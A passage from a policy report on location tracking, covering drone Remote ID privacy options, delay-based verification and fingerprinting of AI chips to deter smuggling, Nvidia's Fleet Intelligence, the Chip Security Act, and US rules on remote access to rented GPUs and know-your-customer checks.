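More detection equipment is coming. The 2025 order opened federal grants to local agencies that want to buy it, and Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) describes a process announced in November for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy it together. Owners had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, and most flights are legal, so an archive of detections will consist mainly of records of people doing nothing wrong.

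The FAA may also return to networked reporting. It told GAO in May 2026 that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would offer a way to provide real-time drone data over a network. Depending on who stores that data, some flights could end up in an archive. The FAA won in 2022 partly because no such archive existed.

### Signals that reveal less

The 2021 rule already contains two ways to reveal a little less. One is the session ID, a temporary identifier that a standard drone may broadcast instead of its serial number. The FAA and police could trace the identifier to the drone, but a stranger couldn't use it to tell that two flights involved the same drone. This would also make it harder for the public to recognise a repeat offender. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that session IDs would not protect individuals from government tracking and would probably shield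 companies from scrutiny. Session IDs also leave the pilot's position in the message, so they wouldn't stop someone from finding and confronting the pilot. The FAA had meant the private internet companies to issue these identifiers, and when it dropped the companies from its plan, it had to find another way to assign them.

A drone can instead broadcast its take-off point, as the add-on modules for older drones do, since a module may have no way of knowing where the controller is. The pilot can then walk away from the published spot, though not far, because the drone must stay in sight. Officers who go to that spot may find no one there. Pilots who stay put gain no privacy, and those who launch from home still reveal where they live. A phone app may also display the take-off point as if it were the pilot's current position.

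Many commenters wanted the pilot's position encrypted so that only the FAA and police could read it. Of the options, this would best protect pilots from their neighbours, but it wouldn't protect them from the state. The FAA rejected encryption as complex and costly, because receivers would need decryption keys and perhaps an internet connection. It also objected that a rescue worker without a key couldn't find the pilot in an emergency, and it wanted the information to be public. These objections are reasonable, but the first two are about cost and equipment, and could weaken as more police forces connect to DiSCVR anyway.

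A system could also blur positions. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) describes a design by Brighente, Conti and Sciancalepore that masks location data and still detects 94% of intrusions into restricted airspace. If a drone added a fresh random error of about 100 metres to a stationary pilot's position every second, a listener could reduce the error to about 10 metres by averaging 100 messages, less than two minutes' worth, because the error of an average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of independent readings. Using the same error for the whole flight would prevent this, but it would also send the police to the wrong place.

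*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) found that no regulation has yet adopted a standard privacy-preserving version of Remote ID, because the proposed designs don't withstand several threats at once. It suggests changing what drones broadcast depending on the situation. A drone might, for instance, broadcast only an identifier over an empty field and add the pilot's position near an airport. Police could then no longer walk straight up to a pilot in the places where they least need to. However, the drone would have to determine its own location reliably, and a pilot near an airport would be as exposed as before.

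## Checking where AI chips are

Remote ID locates a drone's pilot to within about 30 metres. For an AI chip, knowing which country it is in is usually enough, because export laws mostly restrict which countries a chip may go to.

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because people can't copy a chip and a few companies dominate production. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain,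 because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, learns little about chips once they are abroad. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the bureau had "no idea" which ones to investigate first.

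Visiting a data centre doesn't always reveal whether the chips are there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers sent the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

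### Timing a reply

Satellite positioning works poorly for this purpose, since its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Delay-based location verification uses the chip's internet connection instead:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge, such as a random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that only it holds and sends back the result.
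3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and the fresh challenge rules out an old recording.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance. Several landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where their circles overlap.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away. The maximum distance is *vt*/2, where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time. If a smuggler could send the signal by radio, which travels at about 300 km per millisecond, the maximum would be 150 km.

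Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a signal through fibre would need at least 19 milliseconds to get there and back. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km and can't be in China. It is harder to rule out China for a chip in Hanoi, because the border is less than 200 km away and even a 2-millisecond reply could come from across it.

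According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore, so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Supporters of the method report similar or lower accuracy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and describes this as precise enough to identify the country almost every time.

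### Fooling the clock

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a congested network or a roundabout route can also cause a delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden country whenever the timing fails to rule that out. Replies that arrive faster than expected are more dangerous, because they make a distant chip look close. A smuggler might speed up replies by renting a private fibre line that takes a more direct route than the internet does.

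This trick is possible because landmarks have to tolerate honest delays. If honest replies take between 5 and 15 milliseconds, the landmark has to accept anything up to 15. A smuggler with a direct line could use the spare 10 milliseconds to hide a chip 1,000 km further away. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) use the same rule of about 100 km per millisecond of slack in *5G CATS*. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package to make reply times more consistent, though so far they have only simulated it.

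A stricter time limit would catch more smugglers but reject more honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues would accept a limit that rejects one honest reply in a thousand, and would flag a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 tests. If honest failures are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a chip in those tests is about one in a million. They may well not be, since a network fault could delay replies from every chip in a building. But a doubtful result would usually lead to another test, which takes a fraction of a second, whereas after a false alarm about a bag or a parcel, somebody has to stop a traveller or visit an address.

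CSET's researchers compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and asking owners to send chips in. They judged that only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timed replies would cost under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is very little for an industry of this size.

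### Trackers in the shipments

A chip can't respond to a landmark while it is switched off in a crate, so delay-based checks don't work between export and installation, when much of the smuggling happens. During that stage, US authorities have reportedly put secret location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (August 2025) quoted a Reuters report of this, which was based on two people with direct knowledge.

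Agents can lawfully hide a tracker in a shipment before delivery if the seller agrees, as with the can of ether in *Karo*. A tracker may show more than a timed reply would, such as which warehouse took the crate, and that can lead investigators to whoever signed for it. But it reveals nothing about customers whose shipments aren't under suspicion, whereas a general rule on location checks would cover every exported chip.

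### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced opt-in monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers would install themselves. It was meant mainly to help data centres run efficiently. Nvidia also stated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". That month, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built an optional feature that could indicate which country a chip was in.

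The service collects more than location. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server sends data to the company's cloud service on power use, temperature, errors, network links and how heavily each chip is working. The program can't change the server's settings, and anyone can read its source code. The chip also signs measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. This check runs daily or on request, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100s that vendors have openly sold in Shenzhen, get the monitoring but not the signed check.

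The pass-or-fail result is much like the bark of Garfinkel's dog, but the other readings form a log. Months of data on power and workload could show when a company was training a large model. In most cases that information would be a commercial secret, but in a laboratory with two employees the data might also show who was working at night.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push* that the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would continue checking customers' sites in person. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, didn't list the chips covered, and didn't say whether BIS would receive any of the data outside its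 audits.

The figure of 100,000 is less than a quarter of the number of chips smugglers may have moved into China in two years. Smuggled chips are also the least likely to appear in the system, because the program runs on the owner's server and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, the owner can remove it. The new requirement makes removal more suspicious, much as Remote ID is meant to make a drone that isn't broadcasting stand out. But somebody needs a list of the chips that should be reporting, or a reseller who never enrols a chip will go unnoticed.

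### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at the time of enactment.

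Instead of timed replies, the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits at the customer's site or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case make that worry reasonable. Exporters would also have to tell BIS about credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip or tampered with the mechanism.

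In early December 2026 the Act was still not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee's members wanted those measures in the defence bill because it nearly always passes. The bill's final text was not yet out.

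The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Engineers have already built a rough prototype for the H100, so the remaining doubt is mostly about how well the method would work for very large numbers of chips and against determined smugglers.

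### What the check gives away

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill, arguing that a timed reply shows a chip's approximate region but nothing about the models, data or computations on it. Companies would hold the results and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill also may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch.

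These points seem largely right about the timed reply itself. The Action Fund also argues that companies such as Nvidia already collect far more invasive data about their customers. The location check looks modest by comparison, but if customers have to comply through Fleet Intelligence, they could end up sharing the more invasive data too. A landmark needs only a signature and a delay, so a law could require those and leave sharing any other data optional.

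The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law opposes the Act mainly on security grounds. American government agencies, hospitals and military systems use the same chips, so anyone who broke into the mechanism might learn where sensitive systems are, or disable them. The Center compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip a year later.

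The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper chip existed to give the government access to private conversations, whereas an interface that only signs random numbers gives an attacker much less. But new firmware can contain mistakes, and a chip's location can be sensitive even if it identifies nobody. If thousands of chips started responding from an empty stretch of desert, a leaked log might expose a secret military data centre.

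The worry about kill switches is better founded than the bill's wording suggests. An early Senate version would have told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a system that would halt a chip if it stopped passing its location checks. The clause in the Chip Security Act limits what that Act can require but doesn't bind a later Congress. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research on such mechanisms, warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

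Chinese officials have raised similar suspicions. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in summer 2025 about "serious security issues" in its H20 chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Even an unfounded suspicion could reduce Nvidia's sales, since foreign customers may prefer a worse chip to one they think sends information to the US government. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to resist location checks, so its warnings about them deserve some caution.

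### Chips in racks and chips at home

Location checks on data-centre chips seem to raise the fewest privacy concerns of the tracking systems in this report. The chips belong to institutions and stay in racks, so their location doesn't reveal where employees go. The checks also don't identify the users of a chip, who may number in the thousands. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "not invasive", the same rating they give to checks on export paperwork. Under the European test for identifiers, a company's chip number may not be personal data.

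This is mostly right for chips in data centres, but may not be for chips kept elsewhere. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Some contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards, which people also buy to play games at home. A location rule covering every restricted chip, unlike one limited to data centres, could therefore apply to computers in people's homes.

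Testing a chip in somebody's home from a landmark would reveal more than the chip's approximate region, because the reply comes from an IP address. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using IP address databases and information from internet providers to confirm a chip's location. A data centre's IP address leads to a company, but for a private home the provider can link the address to the subscriber, as it could in Breyer's case. Frequent tests would also show when somebody's computer was switched on. Rajaraman and colleagues restrict their design to data centres and business sites, leaving out consumer GPUs in homes. That seems a sensible limit for a law, even though a smuggler could exploit it by buying gaming cards.

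Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central BIS registry of chips' serial numbers and owners, which would let the bureau pick chips at random and ask to see them within a day or two. Most entries would name companies, but when a chip goes missing, someone has to find out which people sold and received it. In recent cases, investigators worked this out from shipping and payment records months or years later. A failed location check would start the same enquiry sooner and limit it to people who had handled the missing chip, a much smaller group than the people whose cold medicine purchases or foreign payments were recorded in a database.

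The more serious weakness is that a chip can stay where it should be and still serve a forbidden customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. Governments have to look at the customers to tell these cases apart, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. Locating chips successfully may therefore increase the pressure to monitor people, as smugglers switch to renting chips in permitted countries.

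### A fingerprint for the chip

Delay-based checks also depend on the chip's secret key. Someone who has the chip might extract the key using laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam. They could then load the key into a decoy in Malaysia and ship the real chip to China, and the decoy would pass every check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising the chip by its physical peculiarities instead of by a key.

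Tee and Happel identify a GPU by the small hardware differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. They make the GPU's many parallel processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the race. The hardware differences make the order vary from chip to chip, so the full list of results serves as a fingerprint.

A single fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. The verifier therefore gives the program a number, called a seed, that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and store the results. A landmark could later send one of those seeds without warning, compare the answer with the stored one, and never use that seed again.

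Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud service. They ran each chip ten times with each of two seeds, which gave 480 fingerprints. For each chip and seed, they registered eight fingerprints and tested the other two by matching each to the most similar registered one. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they were right every time.

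They adapted the race from a 2025 paper by Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz about WebGPU, a browser feature that lets web pages use a visitor's graphics chip. The paper presented the race as a threat to privacy. Someone who deletes a website's cookies to avoid being recognised still has the same manufacturing quirks in their hardware, so the technique that could expose a smuggler's decoy could also help the website follow them.

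Both uses measure a chip, but in the web case the measurement also points to a person, because the chip is in that person's computer and the website can connect it with what they read or buy. A data centre would knowingly agree to run the test as a condition of buying the chip, while a visitor to a website probably wouldn't know it was happening.

Finding a particular person's device is also harder than confirming which chip is answering. In the test, 1.2% of single runs matched one of the 23 wrong chips, or about 0.05% for each wrong chip. If every additional chip brought the same independent risk, a search among 1,000 chips would match a wrong one about 40% of the time. This projection is crude, since a few noisy runs probably caused most of the errors and repeating the test would remove many of them. A location check can avoid the search because the owner says which chip is answering,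 and the landmark compares the reply only with that chip's record. A website looking for one returning visitor among millions has no such claim to check, although it can combine the fingerprint with other clues, such as screen size and language.

A test on 24 chips leaves much uncertain, even for the easier task. The score was perfect, but its 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, and at that rate one round of tests on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 mistakes. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and temperature changes. They also can't rule out that someone without the chip could simulate it well enough to produce its fingerprint.

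The biggest obstacle may be that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the distance calculation depends on milliseconds. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond, that is enough to hide a chip 2,900 km further away, well over the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan. The method would need a much shorter test, or one that nobody could speed up, before it could replace the secret key.

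The stored fingerprints could become a privacy problem if manufacturers registered gaming cards as well. Websites could do little with the fingerprints of H200s, because people don't browse the web on them. But someone who obtained the fingerprints and seeds for gaming cards could try to run the same seeds through a web page, match a visitor's card to its serial number, and look for the buyer's name in the sales records. This might not work, because a browser may not give a page enough control over the chip. Keeping home computers out of the register would avoid the risk.

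## Checking who rents AI chips

A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Singapore from a cloud provider, upload its program and data, train a model and download the result. Location checks can't catch this because the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore separate checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and on its use. Their ratings include these:

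| Subject | Check | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Timing the chip's replies | High | Not invasive |
| Location | Visiting the data centre | High | Invasive |
| User | Thorough know-your-customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| User | Audits of those checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business | Low | Not invasive |
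| Use | Auditing how much computing each customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results, but the pattern is plausible because locating a chip is easier than working out who controls a customer or what the customer intends.

Here, "not invasive" means only that a check relies on information that is public or that the company already reports, so the rating describes the burden on the company. A know-your-customer check requires a seller to find out who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Nobody has to enter the customer's premises or read its data, but the thorough version of the check still collects the names of directors, top executives and significant shareholders.

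### From the chip to the customer

For years American export law mostly didn't restrict renting chips. In January 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. So after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, a Chinese company that couldn't buy them could usually still rent them abroad. Americans who helped to train a model might need a licence if they knew it would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but this requirement covered only a small part of the market.

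Officials and companies began looking at remote users before there was a general rule. In January 2026, the conditions for selling certain chips to China required the recipient to have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Early in November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a "51% non-Chinese quota".

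The Commerce Department then issued an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Such a rule binds people immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

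Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer a chip if it has "knowledge" that the data centre receiving the chip will give certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. The rule doesn't ban renting, and the bureau decides each licence application case by case.

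Suppliers can't avoid having knowledge by refusing to ask. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under existing BIS guidance, suppliers must enquire when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, the owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat probably gives the rule much of its force abroad, because an operator that ignores the rule may be able to keep running its current chips but could struggle to buy the next generation.

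The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. So even the rule's destination requirements depend partly on the customer.

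### How many chips the threshold allows

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers.

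The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on the chip. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) gives a TPP of 4,800 as one of the levels at which export controls apply to a single chip. It would take 2,500 chips at that level to reach the threshold, but only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

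Few individuals will ever rent close to the threshold of about 760 H100s, which would cost about $1.1 million a month at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A student who rents one H100 for a weekend uses about 0.13% of the threshold, and the rule gives the provider no reason to ask who the student's relatives or business partners are.

The threshold measures how much computing capacity a customer rents at one time, not how much computing the customer does in total. A Chinese customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day would exceed it with only 24,000 chip-hours, while one who rents 700 for a year would stay below it and use about 6.1 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. The customer with 700 chips could therefore do that much computing twice in a year.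 A capacity limit is simple to apply because the provider only has to count the chips it has assigned, but a patient customer can still train a fairly strong model under it.

### Renting from five landlords

The rule adds up capacity within a data centre and across "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

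A customer could exploit this by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. It would then have 3,500 chips, more than four times the threshold, without crossing it at any one provider. This works well for running a finished model, because each data centre can answer different users. Training one large model this way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, and connecting the sites closely enough for that might count as linking them. The threshold is therefore likely to hinder large training runs more than running models on a large scale.

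The American log of cold medicine purchases has the opposite gap, since it catches one person who buys from several shops but misses people who pool what they buy.

To audit how much computing customers receive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information through a platform modelled on the arrangements banks use to detect fraud. This would make it harder for customers to avoid detection by splitting their rentals among providers. It could also create a record of what each large customer rents from all providers, which no single provider has now.

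A narrower system could use secure multiparty computation, the technique Garfinkel recommended for comparing phone records without pooling them. The providers would learn which customers had exceeded the limit across all providers and nothing about the others. But the computation would have to match each customer's records from different providers. A customer who used a separate shell company for each contract would appear as several small customers, and somebody would have to investigate who owned the companies.

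### The people behind a customer

The rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. In export law, a "person" can be a human being as well as a company.

Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s. A Cayman Islands company owns 60% of it, and a woman in Shenzhen owns 70% of the Cayman company. Her indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, but she can probably control both companies because she has a majority at each step. The provider has to follow the chain of ownership to find her, because the start-up's address doesn't show who controls it.

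The start-up may still not need a licence, because the requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and neither is obviously based in China. But the provider has had to identify the owner and record what it found to show that it checked. A rule about companies can therefore put a person in the provider's files even when the transaction is lawful.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough check for high-risk cases. The seller collects the customer's registration number, address, ownership structure, intended use and computing locations, and the names of the people who run or own it. Software then compares this information with government lists of restricted companies and people, and with corporate filings that might reveal hidden links. Finally, the seller files a form with BIS confirming that it found no warning signs or resolved any it found.

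A sophisticated buyer can hide the real owner behind a shell company, and screening software will miss the connection if its data is incomplete or out of date. The software can also confuse innocent people with restricted ones, because hundreds of thousands of people share some of the most common Chinese names. A date of birth would often tell them apart, but the provider would have to collect that too.

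Avellar and Grunewald describe the check as a screen before export, not a way to monitor customers continuously. This seriously limits its use for a cloud provider. A chip exporter may sell to a customer once, but a provider's customers can come and go every week, and a customer's ownership can change mid-contract. Since the rule covers later changes in who uses the chips, a careful provider will have to repeat its checks.

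The best defence of these checks is that banks already make similar ones, and that many countries publish the names of company directors. This seems right for controlling owners, since someone who controls a company renting a million dollars' worth of computing a month can't reasonably expect to remain unknown to the supplier. It is less persuasive for small shareholders, or for an executive whose only connection to the chips is a seat on the company's board.

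A director's name is clearly personal data under European data protection law, but the serial number of a company's chip may not be. A provider that moves from checking where chips are to checking who rents them therefore takes on duties it might have avoided by recording only its chips.

### What the bill and the power meter show

A provider can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, because it has to send a bill. It can usually also measure how busy the chips are, how much power they use and how much data passes between them.

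For their proposed audits, Avellar and Grunewald estimate a customer's total computing as

*computing = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips*

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a customer uses 760 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers that are common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If the true utilisation was 20%, the total would be half as large, so a provider that can't measure utilisation may have to estimate it from the power draw.

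It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. When a company trains a large model, its chips may work together on one job for weeks. They draw close to full power, slow down together at short intervals to exchange updates, and send much more data to one another than out of the building. When a company runs a finished model for the public, demand tends to rise during the day and fall at night. The chips work in smaller groups and exchange data steadily with users.

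The method of counting comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argued that cloud providers could measure a customer's computing and recognise large training runs from non-confidential information, most of which the providers already had. The signs of training have since become less distinct. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and a program rewards the good ones, so much of a training run consists of running the model. A company using a finished model to process an enormous archive can also keep its chips near full power for weeks. And a customer could disguise training by adding pauses or pointless calculations, though this would waste expensive chip time.

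Usage records are good evidence of how much computing a customer received but weaker evidence of its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald's audits would mostly measure the amount. Providers would report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year, with billing and utilisation records to support it. A half-yearly total reveals much less than a minute-by-minute record of power use, so the audits would be less intrusive if providers shared detailed records only when an auditor found a discrepancy.

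A provider can make these measurements without knowing the customer's name, since an account number is enough to add up chip-hours. But to apply the November rule, it has to link the account to a legal entity, and the entity to its owners, because the same 1,000 chips may need a licence for a Chinese customer but not for a French one.

### An exemption for recommending videos

The rule's licence requirement for remote access doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares much ordinary business, but it also means the provider may need to know what a customer is doing as well as who the customer is.

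The obvious check is to compare the customer's declared use with its line of business. This might expose a biology laboratory that claims to be running a shoe recommendation system, but it won't help much with a company such as ByteDance, which owns a large video app and develops chatbots. ByteDance could plausibly declare either use, and it could move rented chips from one to the other without a new contract.

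The provider could check usage records for signs of what a customer is running. Traditional recommenders store enormous tables of users and products, so they tend to need a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. But some newer ones use much the same architecture as language models, and could be hard to tell apart from them by power use and network traffic alone. To be certain, a provider would have to inspect the customer's programs, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Most providers will presumably accept a signed declaration and investigate only if something looks odd.

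### Why the threshold may not stay high

The threshold is the main protection for individuals and small companies, and there are several reasons to doubt that it will last.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that work on weapons of mass destruction may not require an exceptional amount of computing power, so a determined group might get enough at home or from smugglers. Customer checks that apply only to huge rentals would miss that group. If the aim shifts from slowing China's largest AI developers to catching a few people designing a pathogen, the government will have a reason to lower the threshold for checks until they cover ordinary customers.

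Checks without a high threshold have a precedent. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, however little they rented. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign.

A fixed threshold will also affect more customers as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved three times, the capacity that costs $1.1 million a month in the example above would cost about $137,000. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reassessing such thresholds periodically or tying them to a known quantity, such as the computing power produced each year. This would keep the checks focused on the largest customers, although a regulator worried about pathogens might not want that.

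Companies can also set a stricter threshold than the law does. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) described a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips would not supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. A single eight-chip H100 server is about 1% of the legal threshold, but under the reported policy, a cloud company that rented one to a Chinese start-up would get no new chips from these sellers.

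This kind of policy also makes customer lists more useful. A seller could check a 51% quota by asking a cloud company for a total, but to confirm that no capacity goes to Chinese firms, the seller or an auditor would need to know every customer's name, including the small ones the rule doesn't restrict. Those customers have no contract with the seller and may not know it has their names.

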